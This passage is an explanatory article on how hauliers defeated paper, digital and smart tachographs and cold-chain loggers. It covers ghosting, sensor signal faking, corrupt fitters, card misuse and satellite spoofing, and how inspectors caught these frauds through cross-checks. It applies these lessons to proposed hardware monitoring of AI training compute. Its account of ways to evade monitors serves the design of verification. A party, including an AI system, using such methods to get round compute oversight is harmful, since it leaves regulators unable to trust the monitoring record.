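# What tachograph and cold-chain tampering teaches about monitoring AI compute

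## What are these devices, and why are they compared with AI chips?

A tachograph is a device in a lorry or coach that records speed, distance and the driver's working and rest times. A cold-chain recorder logs the temperature of food or medicines in the cold chain, the refrigerated storage and transport that keeps them within a set temperature range on their way to the buyer. Both devices let someone who was not on the journey check afterwards what happened on it. But both are held by the business under inspection, which can often make money by falsifying the record. Researchers have proposed monitors for AI chips and data centres to check how much computing goes into training an AI model, and these would be in the same position.

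EU law requires a tachograph in goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and in vehicles that can carry more than nine people including the driver, with some exceptions, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Since July 2026 the requirement has also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international work. In older tachographs, a stylus scratched the vehicle's speed onto a waxed paper disc that turned once every 24 hours, according to *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020). Digital tachographs, which took over in new vehicles from 2006, have a motion sensor at the gearbox and a recording part, called the vehicle unit, in the cab. Each driver carries a driver card, a smartcard that identifies them and stores their hours. Mechanics use a workshop card to calibrate the device. "Smart" tachographs, in new vehicles since 2019, add satellite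 positioning and a radio link to the roadside.

The rules address driver tiredness. The EU limits driving to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, with maximums of 56 hours a week and 90 a fortnight (van Schagen, 2021, *Road Safety Thematic Report*). Drivers must normally rest for at least 11 hours a day.

A cold-chain recorder is simpler: a temperature probe with a clock and a memory, though many now also send their readings over the mobile network. Quick-frozen food in the EU must stay at −18 °C or colder, though brief deviations are allowed, and operators must record the air temperature around it and keep the records for at least a year. Most vaccines need to stay between 2 and 8 °C. There is no single official device, as there is for lorries, so operators choose among commercial loggers. The first person to read the log is often the customer deciding whether to accept the load.

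### Why an operator would falsify the record

Limits on driving hours raise hauliers' costs. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (Anderson, 1998), a study for the British transport department, gives the example of a haulier that runs one lorry a day in each direction between Dundee and Southampton. The trip is about 800 km and takes about ten hours, too long for one driver to do every day, so the haulier needs four drivers. A competitor that does the same work with two drivers saves two wages and can charge less. In a British union poll that Anderson cites, 40% of employed drivers said that in the previous month they had been asked to exceed their duty hours. EU law forbids operators to give drivers incentives that could encourage misuse of the tachograph.

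Drivers can have motives for tampering besides greed. trans.info's *No space, no rest* reports on a survey of drivers that the German testing organisation DEKRA carried out for its 2026 road safety report. Almost two-thirds said they had repeatedly had to park on access roads, exit lanes or roadsides to comply with the rest rules, and more than half said they regularly drove over 20 km extra to find a space. A tired driver who can't find a legal place to stop has a reason to want a record that understates driving time, whatever the employer thinks.

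Drivers may also tamper with a tachograph just to go faster, because a lorry's speed limiter takes its signal from it. This interferes with the record of hours as well. *Monitoring and Metering* calls linking the two a design error, because it combines targets that should be kept separate. Many operators, however, want accurate records, because they use them to catch drivers stealing fuel. In the 1990s, such theft could cost 5,000 ecus (the euro's forerunner) per vehicle per year.

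Cold-chain carriers have a financial motive to falsify temperature logs. Refrigeration burns fuel, and if the log shows a few warm hours, a saleable cargo may have to be discarded at the carrier's expense. A vaccine that has been too warm usually looks the same as one that has not, so the log may be the buyer's only evidence.

### Tiredness and lorry crashes

Crashes involving heavy goods vehicles killed 3,040 people in the EU in 2019, 14% of all road deaths. Around 90% of the dead were other road users (van Schagen and Goldenbeld, 2023, *Road Safety Thematic Report*). These crashes accounted for 13% of EU road deaths in 2023, according to NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens. In the United States, large-truck crashes killed 5,340 people in 2024, only 17% of them in the truck (IIHS, 2026, *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks*).

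The share of these deaths caused by fatigue is much less certain. FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025), the official American count, lists 71 of 5,758 truck drivers in fatal crashes, or 1.2%, as asleep or fatigued. Van Schagen gives an estimate of 15 to 20% for serious crashes of all kinds, and more for those involving trucks, but the studies behind it range from 5% to 50%. Figures for trucks alone also vary. FleetOwner reported that a study of 624 European truck crashes, which the hauliers' international union co-commissioned, found fatigue in 6% of them. An older estimate on the European Commission's road safety site is about 20% of fatal truck crashes.

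Most of this spread comes from differences in method. Police rarely record fatigue, because they have no test for it and the aftermath of a crash masks the signs. Researchers who infer fatigue from the time of night and the absence of skid marks find far more. FMCSA also warns that the databases it draws on contain no data on causation or fault. The 1.2% is probably best read as a minimum, and the 15 to 20% as a rough central estimate that could be far off for lorries.

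The same difficulty explains why tachographs exist. Nobody can measure tiredness at the roadside, so legislators limit driving hours instead of setting a limit on tiredness, as they do for alcohol. Hours are a proxy, because a driver can be within the law and still exhausted. Temperature is also a proxy for whether a medicine still works. Compute, meaning the processing used to train or run an AI model, would be a proxy for what the model can do. The EU's AI Act already uses it this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

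### Three kinds of tamper protection

Engineers have three terms for protecting a device against the person who holds it.

- A tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with. A household safe is an example.
- On a tamper-evident device, interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The plastic ring under a bottle cap, which snaps the first time anyone opens the bottle, does this job.
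- A tamper-responding device acts on interference by itself. Many card terminals in shops erase their cryptographic keys if someone opens the casing.

The traditional tachograph relied heavily on tamper evidence, in the form of a wire and lead seal on the motion sensor. A seal is useful only if an inspector checks it and can rule out innocent causes of damage, which is not always easy. Anderson noted that steam cleaning often destroyed tachograph seals. The logs of digital units are also ambiguous, because an "event" is officially defined as an abnormality that may come from attempted fraud, and a "fault" as one that may come from a malfunction. A tamper-responding device can act without an inspector, but it penalises honest users if it wipes its keys after a jolt or a power cut, so its makers have to choose the trigger carefully.

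These protections do not make a device tamper-proof. A draft EU regulation of 1997 required the whole digital tachograph system to be tamper-proof, and Anderson replied that the smartcards then available in Europe could not achieve this. By then, engineers largely agreed that tamper resistance is useful, but that designers should expect it to fail eventually and build in a way to recover.

### From the gearbox to the fine

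These monitors depend on a chain of eight stages: a physical event, a sensor, a link that carries the signal, a recorder, cryptographic keys, stored data, an inspector and a sanction. The case of the Dundee lorry, with a modern tachograph on board, involves all eight.

The driver puts a driver card into the vehicle unit and sets off. The physical event is the rotation of the shaft that drives the wheels. The motion sensor turns this rotation into electrical pulses, and a cable (the link) carries them in encrypted form to the vehicle unit (the recorder) in the cab. The vehicle unit converts the pulses into speed and distance, using a calibration that an approved workshop has set for that lorry. It attributes the driving time to the holder of the inserted card.

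The sensor and the vehicle unit share a secret key, set when a workshop pairs them, which lets the unit recognise its own sensor. Other keys let the unit and the driver cards sign their records, so that later changes can be detected. The vehicle unit stores about a year of history and the driver card about 28 days. A smart tachograph also records the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day and every three hours in between.

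Suppose an inspector stops the lorry in the Midlands and reads the card. It shows a third ten-hour day that week, which breaks the daily limits that Britain shares with the EU. The penalty is a fine, but until March 2018 British officers could not impose one on the spot for past offences they found in the records. They had to start a prosecution, which reached a local court some months later. Foreign drivers often did not turn up, and those who stayed away paid nothing, even if every earlier stage had worked.

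A failure early in the chain is harder to see. In sensor-level fraud, a false signal enters at the sensor, and the vehicle unit encrypts it, signs it with a valid signature and stores it. In procedural fraud, the operator leaves the device intact and exploits the rules, papers or people around it. About 70% of the offences in one British survey of convictions from the 1990s were procedural. Cryptography does little against either type. It often helps to cross-check the record against evidence the operator does not control, such as toll or delivery data. Sometimes the route is enough, because a lorry that has gone from Dundee to Southampton cannot have covered only 600 km. Anderson found that inspectors caught tampering more often through checks like this than by technical examination of the equipment.

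Refrigerated transport has the same stages in a looser form. The event is a change in the air temperature around the goods, the sensor is a probe, and the inspector is often the customer's warehouse, which can refuse the load as a sanction.

### The same chain for an AI training run

Training a large AI model means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, usually in one or a few data centres. Some of the monitoring equipment this would need is on the market and some is only a proposal. The general name for it is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into AI chips or servers that reports on or limits their use. Stage by stage, the counterparts are roughly these:

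- The physical event is the arithmetic that the chips carry out to train the model.
- The sensor would be a counter on the chip, or a meter outside it that measures something related, such as electricity use.
- The link would be the wiring and network that carry the readings away, which the data-centre operator normally controls.
- The recorder would be a protected component that turns readings into a log of how much computing took place and when.
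- The keys would be secrets inside the chip, with which it signs an attestation: a statement about its identity, its software or the work it did.
- The stored data would be those logs and attestations, perhaps along with saved copies of the model from different points in its training.
- The inspector would be a regulator, an international body or, under a treaty, another government.
- The sanction might be a fine or a cut-off from new chips, and between states it could be anything from a protest to economic retaliation.

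### The monitored party holds the device

Unlike a speed camera, which belongs to the police and stands on a public road, a tachograph belongs to the haulier and spends every night in a private yard. The law requires the haulier to take it to an approved workshop only once every two years. That leaves plenty of time to tamper with it, and a failed attempt can often look like a breakdown.

The arrangement is old. *Monitoring and Metering* recounts that James Watt charged royalties on his steam engines by fitting them with sealed counters that recorded their revolutions, and his inspectors read the counters periodically. Unlike taxi drivers, who gain from a high reading, Watt's customers gained from a low one, as lorry drivers do and as an AI developer subject to a compute limit would.

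The question is how transport operators defeated their monitors, what regulators did about it, which of those measures worked, and how much of this would carry over to chips and data centres. The analogy needs testing one stage at a time, since it could easily hold for sensors and fail for sanctions. It might fail because there are millions of lorries but few of the largest data centres, or because the party with something to hide may be a government rather than a haulage firm. A lorry without a tachograph also still has to use the public road, where an inspector can stop it, whereas an inspector might never come across undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that nobody has told the verifying party about.

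## How did operators cheat the paper-chart tachograph?

Operators cheated mostly through the paperwork. The best evidence is a January 1998 survey by the Vehicle Inspectorate, the agency that then enforced the rules. It covered 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators. Anderson used it to classify the offences by the part of the system they targeted.

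| What the offence struck | Drivers (854) | Operators (206) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and papers (procedural fraud) | 68% | 71% |
| Power or signal supply to the instrument | 25% | 21% |
| The instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Supply or instrument, by a radio-controlled device | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

The sample is about as large as one year's convictions for falsified work records. *Road hauliers*, a written answer in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, gives between 1,145 and 1,319 findings of guilt a year for this offence from 1990 to 1993.

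### Ghosting

Ghosting makes a firm appear to have more drivers than it has. Suppose the haulier running between Dundee and Southampton, which needs four drivers to stay legal, employs only two. The two drivers set out from opposite ends, meet at Penrith in Cumbria, swap lorries, put fresh charts in the tachographs and drive home. Each has driven all day, but the driving is split between two charts from different lorries.

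Drivers had to carry their charts for the current week and for the last driving day of the week before. If an inspector stops the Southampton driver on his way home, he produces that day's chart from Penrith to Southampton, the previous day's from Southampton to Penrith, and earlier charts that keep alternating direction. Together they make it look as if he drives one leg a day and sleeps every other night in Penrith, which would be legal. The charts he keeps back look like those of a second, fictitious driver.

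These charts all accurately record what a lorry did. Only the account of who was driving is false, so an inspector could take the tachograph apart and find nothing wrong with it. The fraud is much easier to detect at the operator's office, where an inspector can compare the charts from both lorries with the payroll. *Monitoring and Metering* notes that the fraud was even harder to detect on the Continent, where a driver might work out of depots in France, Belgium and the Netherlands on successive days.

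The haulage trade also used the word "ghost" for a record in the name of a person who was not driving. This fraud is older than the compulsory tachograph. *'Ghost' drivers signed Walsh's records* (1969), in the British trade magazine Commercial Motor, reported on a Lancashire haulier prosecuted over false handwritten log sheets, 80 of which carried the signatures of ghost drivers. *Number's up for tacho fraud* (Hagan, 2008) described a driver who had filled in tachograph charts for a colleague he had made up. The tachograph recorded speed and distance automatically, but drivers still wrote their own names on the chart, so they could write a false one.

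Other procedural offences involved tampering with the clock, falsifying the details written on the chart, or driving without a chart in the machine. Anderson thought that normally honest drivers improvised many of these when they were running late and under pressure to deliver, and that an alert roadside officer would probably notice. Ghosting, by contrast, needs a timetable and often the operator's collusion. The courts could punish even a single procedural fraud severely. Commercial Motor (1996) reported that an operator had lost an appeal against a six-month prison sentence for one false entry, after driving two lorries on two charts without declaring it.

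### Interference with the signal and the instrument

The next largest group of offences involved tampering with the link between the gearbox and the cab, or with the tachograph's power supply. Either way, the chart showed the lorry as stationary or slower than it really was while it was on the motorway. Offences involving the instrument itself were mostly miscalibration. The six convictions for radio-controlled devices involved equipment that a driver could switch on and off from the cab, so the tachograph worked normally the rest of the time. In Hansard (1998), the transport minister Glenda Jackson declined to describe the methods in case people imitated them.

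Manufacturers' countermeasures had mixed results. Armoured cable reduced one common form of interference, but the changeover cost many millions of ecus, partly because the supply chain was full of lorries with the old cable. One manufacturer put the tachograph on the same circuit as the anti-lock brakes, so that drivers who cut power to the tachograph would also lose the anti-lock brakes, but many cut it anyway.

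In practice the categories overlap. Commercial Motor reported that a Cheshire haulier admitted eight falsification offences. The prosecution described three types: false names on charts, interference with the power supply and unrecorded working time. An operator who wanted more hours from a lorry presumably used whichever method was convenient at the time.

### Why fitters mattered

Tampering often depended on a fitter, the mechanic who installs, calibrates and seals tachographs. Anderson reports that fitters took bribes, some to apply seals that would not break when they should and others to set the instrument to record too low a speed.

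A corrupt fitter does more harm than a missing seal, because a missing seal gives inspectors a reason to look further, while the fitter's intact seal makes a false record look reliable. Police who stopped a speeding lorry but could not find the hidden device had difficulty getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. The fitter was also hard to prosecute, because workshops held the seals rather than individual mechanics, which made it difficult to prove who had applied a particular one.

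Jewell's *Suspended licences for tachograph fiddle* reports a case that reached court. Magistrates fined a tachograph technician £1,150 for helping two Welsh tipper operators falsify records with devices he had fitted to their lorries. An examiner told the later disciplinary inquiry that defeating the tachographs' diagnostic features had taken expert knowledge. The official who revoked the technician's lorry licence said the technician had been "in a position of trust". It is unknown how often technicians helped operators cheat, and the 1998 survey would not show their convictions because it counted only drivers and operators.

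Honest workshops could miss tampering too. Commercial Motor's *Widespread fiddles* (1990) describes a court case that year in which staff at a truck dealer testified that they were not surprised to find hidden switches in lorries that came in for servicing. They also said that when a haulier wanted a lorry resealed, they did so after a quick visual check. To be certain that nobody had tampered with it, they would have had to strip out the whole electrical system, which customers were unlikely to pay for.

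### How inspectors found out

Inspecting the lorry often revealed no evidence of tampering, so most detection relied on checking the chart against things a false signal does not change, such as the fuel bill, the ferry ticket and the distance between two towns.

The most detailed public example is a two-year investigation of a haulier in Wisbech, in eastern England, which Commercial Motor (1996) followed to the end. After a tip-off, the Inspectorate watched the firm's lorries for three months. Then 18 police officers raided the offices and the drivers' homes and found the devices. The examiner in charge still had to show that the firm had used them, but the charts, which he called "almost too perfect", showed very few irregularities.

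The examiner checked the fuel receipts, which showed that the lorries had burned more fuel than their recorded distance could account for. Delivery receipts and duplicate invoices showed more work than the charts recorded. The port of Felixstowe photographed every driver beside a date and time stamp as they left, and one of the firm's drivers had apparently reached Edinburgh three hours after leaving. The examiner proved that the devices had concealed at least 43,000 km of driving, and thought the true figure was probably double. The haulier and the man who had fitted the devices both went to prison.

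Other cases turned on different documents:

- Police compared the charts of a Southampton firm with the time sheets it used to calculate pay. Many, if not all, of its drivers were being paid for far more driving than their charts showed. The judgment, the Court of Appeal's *JF Alford Transport Ltd & Ors, R v* (1997), accepted that no analysis of the charts alone would have disclosed an offence.
- In 1998 the Inspectorate compared charts with a quarry's weighbridge records, in an exercise Commercial Motor names as Operation Flintstone.
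- Commercial Motor's *Drivers in the doghouse* describes a driver whose chart had him leaving Portsmouth docks at 15:40. A police officer had seen him at that moment in Andover, well inland. This was a "silent check", in which officers note passing lorries and ask for the charts later.

Some investigations started only by luck. The 1990 switch case came to light because a lorry was in an accident while its chart showed the driver resting. Commercial Motor's *Biker jailed on tacho charges* (1992) describes an inquiry that began when rival hauliers complained that one firm was always undercutting them. Competitors are a useful source because they know what a legal journey costs and lose money when somebody else does it for less.

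All of this depends on the papers surviving. Anderson implies that operators burned them deliberately, remarking that an operator's office would often burn down when inspectors ordered him to produce pay records, weighbridge slips and ferry tickets. *Monitoring and Metering* adds that many haulage firms worked out of cheap wooden sheds, far enough from the lorries that a fire would not reach them. Felixstowe's photographs were valuable partly because the haulier could not burn them.

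### The move to electronic instruments

Anderson writes that the change from mechanical to electronic tachographs "led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply". A convincing explanation is that electrical pulses can be interrupted without breaking anything. In the older instruments, a rotating cable carried the gearbox's movement to the cab, and anyone who tried to jam it was likely to break the cable or strip the gears. With electronic tachographs, operators could also stop the distance counter, which removed one of the figures an inspector would have used to spot other frauds. Enforcers also needed time to recognise each new technique.

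The "tenfold" claim is harder to accept as it stands. The survey's percentages work out to about 234 convictions for supply tampering with electronic instruments and about 23 with mechanical ones, also a ratio of ten to one. Anderson gives no separate figures for before and after the change. If the claim rests on this ratio, it compares two kinds of instrument at one time, and the ratio depends heavily on how many of each were on the road.

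By the time of the survey, there were probably far more electronic tachographs than mechanical ones. In Commercial Motor's *Veederloot times it right* (1990), the sales director of Britain's only tachograph manufacturer said that electronic units had largely replaced mechanical instruments over the previous 20 years. If nine lorries in ten had electronic tachographs, and drivers tampered with both types equally often, nine convictions in ten would involve electronic ones even if cheating had not increased.

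Convictions for tampering with the instrument itself show the opposite pattern, with roughly 44 for mechanical devices and 13 for electronic ones. *Monitoring and Metering* says this offence declined through the 1990s because the cable had become the easier target. So some of the rise in interference with the supply probably came from people who would once have altered the instrument. The new design clearly created a weak point, but we can't tell whether it increased tampering overall, or by how much, without knowing the make-up of the fleet.

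### How common was it?

Anderson estimates that perhaps 5–10% of drivers offended persistently and about half offended occasionally, which he describes as the consensus of informed people in Britain. The persistent offenders tended to work for certain operators. When inspectors examined those operators' vehicles closely, 20–40% had signs of past tampering, such as defective seals, calibration faults or suspiciously loose wiring. This range covers only firms with a bad record, not the whole British fleet, and some of the damaged seals may have had innocent causes. One firm with more than a dozen tachograph convictions had over 500 trucks, so the offenders were not all small operators.

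The rate of falsification could be very high within a single bad firm. Cumbria Constabulary's *Operation Oulton* describes a haulier with three lorries and six drivers, including the owner, whose case reached court in June 1998. Investigators found 53 false records in four weeks, or about two per driver per week, and most of the fleet had wiring that disabled the tachograph. They suspected there were more but could not find the evidence to prove it.

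Surveys of drivers and firms produced much larger numbers, although for a different offence. John Whitelegg, writing in Commercial Motor, cited a German study of 217 operators in which 93% broke the rules on driving hours and rest, and full compliance would have raised costs by an average of 22%. In a survey of 650 drivers at a Dutch-German border crossing, 84% admitted at least one violation per journey. These figures show how many had a reason to falsify their charts, but they are only indirect evidence of how many did, because a driver can exceed the hours and still leave an accurate chart.

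The official counts are much lower. The Inspectorate reported 775 offences of interfering with tachographs and their records from April to December 1997, excluding those the police detected. It checked 1,770,271 charts in 1997–98, according to a later answer in Hansard (1998). If offences continued at the same rate for the full year, there was about one for every 1,700 charts checked.

If only 5% of drivers were persistent offenders and each of them falsified one chart in ten, one chart in 200 would have been false, and the Inspectorate would have reported fewer than one in eight of the false charts it handled. This calculation is rough, as is the estimate it uses, and a single offence might cover several charts. But the assumptions are fairly mild, and the drivers in the Cumbrian case falsified much more than one chart in ten.

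### What convictions can and can't show

The number of convictions for a type of fraud is the number of frauds multiplied by the chance of detecting one and proving it in court. Where that chance varies widely between types, the shares in the table are a poor guide to what drivers were doing. There were six convictions for radio-controlled devices, yet Anderson cites intelligence that their use was becoming widespread, and attributes the low number to the difficulty of finding them. If a procedural fraud were fifty times as likely to end in a conviction, those six would represent as much offending as 300 procedural convictions. Nobody knows the true multiple, but the Wisbech case took two years and a van full of documents, so fifty does not seem absurd.

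Conviction figures also depend on staffing. The Wisbech examiner, retired by the time the magazine interviewed him, doubted that the Inspectorate would bring another such case, because it had too few staff for work that labour-intensive. A later fall in convictions for hidden devices could therefore mean fewer devices or just fewer examiners.

The count of 206 operators against 854 drivers is a poor guide to who was responsible, because it probably undercounts operators. At the Southampton firm, 19 of about 40 drivers pleaded guilty to making false entries, and a jury convicted the company, its managing director and its transport manager of aiding and abetting them. The Court of Appeal quashed all three convictions, although it called the circumstances "highly suspicious". The transport manager had seen time sheets that showed drivers were exceeding their hours, but the prosecution had to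 prove he knew the charts were false, and it had no evidence that he had ever compared the time sheets with the charts. That requirement is reasonable in a criminal court, but it would have made it difficult to convict a manager who took care never to make the comparison.

Even the offence named in a conviction can mislead. In most of the Operation Flintstone cases, the charge changed from knowingly making a false chart to failing to keep a complete record. A minister explained in Hansard (2003) that official figures for "tampering" also included tampering with the paper chart, so they mix offences that the 1998 survey separated.

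The bias could have raised or lowered the procedural share. Clumsy paper frauds were easy to catch and are probably overrepresented, but well-run ghosting, with the operator's help, may have been as hard to prove as a hidden switch. However many hidden switches the inspectors missed, more than 700 of the convictions involved no tampering with the device, and better seals and cables would not have prevented those offences. This was one reason Anderson doubted the digital replacement.

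The British mix of offences also doesn't represent Europe's. Drivers falsify charts because somebody might inspect them, and in some countries inspections were rare. Anderson's industry sources named two member states where chart sales were negligible, which suggests that many drivers there were not using the tachograph at all. A survey of convictions in those countries would have found very little tampering.

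## Did digital and smart tachographs stop the cheating?

Digital and smart tachographs did not stop the cheating, and it is hard to say how much they reduced it because nobody collected fraud statistics that would allow a comparison with paper devices. The EU made digital tachographs compulsory in new vehicles in 2006 and has tightened the design several times since. Most of these changes made a particular fraud harder, but drivers and operators could still cheat in another way or use an older lorry that the new rules didn't cover.

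### The design of 2006

The digital tachograph included a countermeasure to each of the main paper-chart frauds. A personal smartcard replaced the chart to prevent ghosting and invented drivers, so that the record of a driver's hours would stay with them from lorry to lorry. The motion sensor encrypted its signal before sending it to the vehicle unit, to prevent interference with the cable.

National authorities issue company cards and control cards, as well as driver and workshop cards, under the current tachograph law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014). A company card lets a haulier read and download its own data, and a control card gives an inspector access to the data in vehicle units and driver cards.

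The cards and vehicle units hold cryptographic keys backed by certificates. A single European root authority certifies an authority in each country, which certifies the keys in that country's cards and equipment. When a driver inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit check each other's certificates. A Portuguese card works in a Polish lorry because both sets of certificates lead back to the same root. An inspector's software can check the signature on a downloaded record in the same way. If a key leaks in any such system, nobody can trust the data it certifies, as the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) points out.

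Motion sensors needed a separate arrangement, because a garage may have to replace one at any time. Garages would probably have abused a hotline that gave them the keys. Some fitters were already colluding with drivers, and *Monitoring and Metering* notes that garage staff had misused similar helplines to get unlocking data for stolen cars. In the solution it describes, a new vehicle unit accepts only the first sensor that sends it a secret key. Replacing that sensor requires a workshop card, and the unit permanently records the change. In practice, one model recorded the change with the same error code as a power cut.

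### Why encryption did not stop false signals

Encryption protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. Once digital tachographs went on sale, the sellers of the radio-controlled cable devices released a new product that gave the sensor a false motion to measure.

By 2011 this kind of sensor-level fraud was well known. The European Commission reported that manipulation devices were openly on sale and that television programmes in several countries had explained the simplest kind, which used magnets. The Commission had no count of cases, but two enforcement networks, TISPOL for traffic police and Euro Contrôle Route for transport inspectorates, estimated that such devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences. The Commission also found weaknesses in the encryption itself, which it said might allow manipulation in future. As far as it knew, five years after the launch,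 cheats were bypassing the encryption without having to break it.

False signals often left traces in the data, such as acceleration or braking that no lorry could manage. The hardware behind them was harder to find because motion sensors sit where an officer at the roadside cannot easily reach them. Confirming a suspicion usually meant sending the lorry to a workshop. Seals helped less than they should have because the EU set no minimum standard for them. Some were fragile or easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some operators sealed parts that did not need a seal, to avoid fines from officers who did not know the rules. This made real tampering harder to recognise.

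The EU first responded in 2009 with the European Commission's *Commission Directive 2009/4/EC*, which requires member states to search for manipulation devices during their checks, where appropriate. It specifically covers devices that alter the data "prior to encryption". It also added software to inspectors' standard equipment for verifying digital signatures and examining a vehicle's speed in detail. *Monitoring and Metering* describes the directive as a law prohibiting manipulation devices, but its operative text is about inspection.

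The European Commission responded with new technical requirements in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009). Since October 2012, new digital tachographs have had to compare the motion sensor's readings with at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor detects no movement while the other source detects movement for more than a minute, the vehicle unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". New motion sensors also had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to them by making the vehicle unit log a fault.

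A second source is a much better defence against sensor-level fraud than stronger encryption, because a cheat now has to make the readings from two instruments match. But it only provides evidence of tampering and does not stop the lorry. The regulation also did not require working units to be replaced, so a lorry built in 2011 could legally keep the weaker design. The European Commission expected the change to make manipulation "more complicated, but not impossible".

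### Genuine cards in the wrong hands

The same two enforcement networks estimated that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved misused driver cards. Much of this needed no technical skill. Drivers reported their cards lost or stolen and got extra ones from other countries' authorities, or they borrowed cards from people who rarely used them. *Monitoring and Metering* gives the example of a driver with two addresses, who can be both Jean Moulin of Toulouse and Jean Moulin of Antwerp.

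A driver with two cards can split a long day between two accurate, properly signed records, much as drivers used to do with two paper charts. Certificates do not prevent this, because both cards are real. A valid signature shows which card was in the vehicle unit, but not who was driving.

The EU's remedy was TACHOnet, which lets national authorities check whether an applicant already has a card elsewhere. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark had not connected to it, and Lithuania was answering fewer than 70% of the requests it received. Member states have had to share data through it since 2018, but *Monitoring and Metering* reported in 2020 that it did not seem to work very well, partly because a driver might leave out a middle name in one country. Smart tachographs added a modest safeguard by treating a driver's older card as invalid once the driver has used a newer one in the same unit.

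Drivers still misuse cards. In October 2026, inspectors in The Hague found a lorry driver using somebody else's card, according to Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026).

Workshop cards are a greater risk than driver cards, because someone who misuses one can erase evidence of past driving. Britain makes mechanics pass a criminal records check before they get one. The check can miss offenders, because the courts often convict a company instead of an individual, and the owners of a crooked workshop can set up a new firm behind nominee directors.

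Most of the fitters who had sealed and calibrated paper tachographs also moved to the new system. Authorities chose the digital workshops from the existing network and tried to leave out those with a history of fraud, which the European Commission estimated at around 30%. Even an honest workshop depends on hauliers for its income, and some hauliers own the workshop that calibrates their tachographs. The Commission concluded that "it is not possible to have security without trusted workshops".

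### What inspectors lost with the paper chart

Under a microscope, a paper chart showed the lorry's speed second by second. Anderson estimated that each chart held the equivalent of several tens of kilobytes of data. The driver card in the 1998 prototype had a little over five kilobytes for a driver's records, so it carried only a summary. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, Germany had wanted a memory device that could hold the detail, but France insisted on a smartcard after lobbying by its smartcard industry. In the plans Anderson examined, the vehicle unit would keep the full speed history for only 24 hours.

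Experienced inspectors could sense when a paper chart was wrong, even if they could not immediately say why. A digital record indicates that the driver either broke a rule or did not, which gives an inspector less reason to look further. Police had also used the charts to work out a lorry's route when investigating illegal dumping of toxic waste.

Losing place names was probably more serious. Drivers had written on each chart where the working day began and ended, and inspectors could compare this with the recorded distance. The digital tachograph of 2006 required them to enter only the country. Enforcement officers told the European Commission that this had made their work harder, and the Commission called the entry practically useless for enforcement. Most tampering had been found through such comparisons, so although the new device had better cryptography, inspectors had less to check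 its records against.

Digital cards also created a new excuse for missing records. A driver whose card breaks may drive without one for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of cards a year, so a driver who occasionally breaks one on purpose is difficult to prosecute.

### Adding satellite positions

The first smart tachograph, introduced in 2019, restored some of the lost information by periodically recording the lorry's position. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, written for the Commission by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, explains that the satellite signal also serves as a second source of motion data. Its radio link lets an officer read a few warning signs from a passing lorry and decide whether to stop it. The device does not keep a continuous record of the route, which privacy law in some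 countries would have made difficult.

The 2019 design also has stronger cryptography. But EU law requires different generations of cards and vehicle units to work together, so drivers could keep using first-generation cards in smart tachographs. The main exception is that a first-generation workshop card cannot calibrate a smart unit. Because of this compatibility, the authorities didn't have to replace millions of driver cards at once, but the older cryptography stayed in use for longer.

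The second version, in new vehicles since 21 August 2023, automatically records each border crossing. It also records where the lorry loads and unloads, if the driver enters the operation. These additions are also meant to help inspectors enforce the EU's limits on cabotage (haulage inside a country by a foreign operator), which are hard to enforce without knowing where a lorry has been. The second version also sends more data over the radio link, including driving times.

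Satellite positioning is also open to fraud at the sensor, because a false signal can mislead a receiver about where it is (spoofing). The second version was therefore meant to use an authentication service from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, that adds a digital signature to the navigation data. The service was not ready in time, so the first units of that version worked without it, and owners would later have to take them to a workshop for an upgrade.

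Galileo's OSNMA service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). New lorries and buses have had to support OSNMA since December 2025, and EUSPA, the EU's space agency, expects almost all European heavy vehicles and light commercial vehicles to have it by 2028. Until then, many smart tachographs will record positions they cannot authenticate.

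Authentication reduces the problem but does not remove it. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming, although it lets a receiver detect navigation data that did not come from Galileo. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, adds that an attacker can still spoof a position calculated from authentic data. A receiver works out its position from both the contents and the arrival times of the signals, but the signature covers only the contents. The motion sensor had a similar weakness, because a genuine message could contain a false measurement. A future Galileo service would authenticate the ranging signal itself.

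Still, faking a position is much harder than interrupting a cable, because the false position now has to match the motion sensor's data, the border records and any toll or delivery data an inspector can obtain.

### Old and new devices side by side

Each new design at first applied only to new vehicles, and lorries last a long time. At the end of 2010, only about 1.5 million of the EU's six million vehicles with tachographs had digital ones. *Monitoring and Metering* puts the whole changeover at fourteen years. Retrofitting was possible but expensive because it required custom engineering. One supplier told Anderson that it sold 19 replacement tachographs in a year when it repaired 20,000.

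The ghosting fraud was easier with a mixed fleet. A firm with an old lorry and a new one could record half of a driver's day on a paper chart and half on a card, and an inspector who saw only one record would find nothing wrong. The all-paper version was riskier because the driver had two charts and might hand over the wrong one.

*Monitoring and Metering* also suggests that some operators may have bought digital tachographs early because they were easier to cheat. Its evidence is that about 20% of the fleet had them by 2008, somewhat more than one would expect. The European Commission's figures give little support to this. Europe registered about 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year, so ordinary purchases alone would have put about 1.6 million digital tachographs on the road in the first four years, close to the actual number.

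The EU eventually required retrofitting, but only for vehicles that work outside the country where they are registered. They had to change to the second-version smart tachograph by these dates:

| Existing device | In new vehicles from | Replacement deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-chart tachograph | 1986 | 31 December 2024 |
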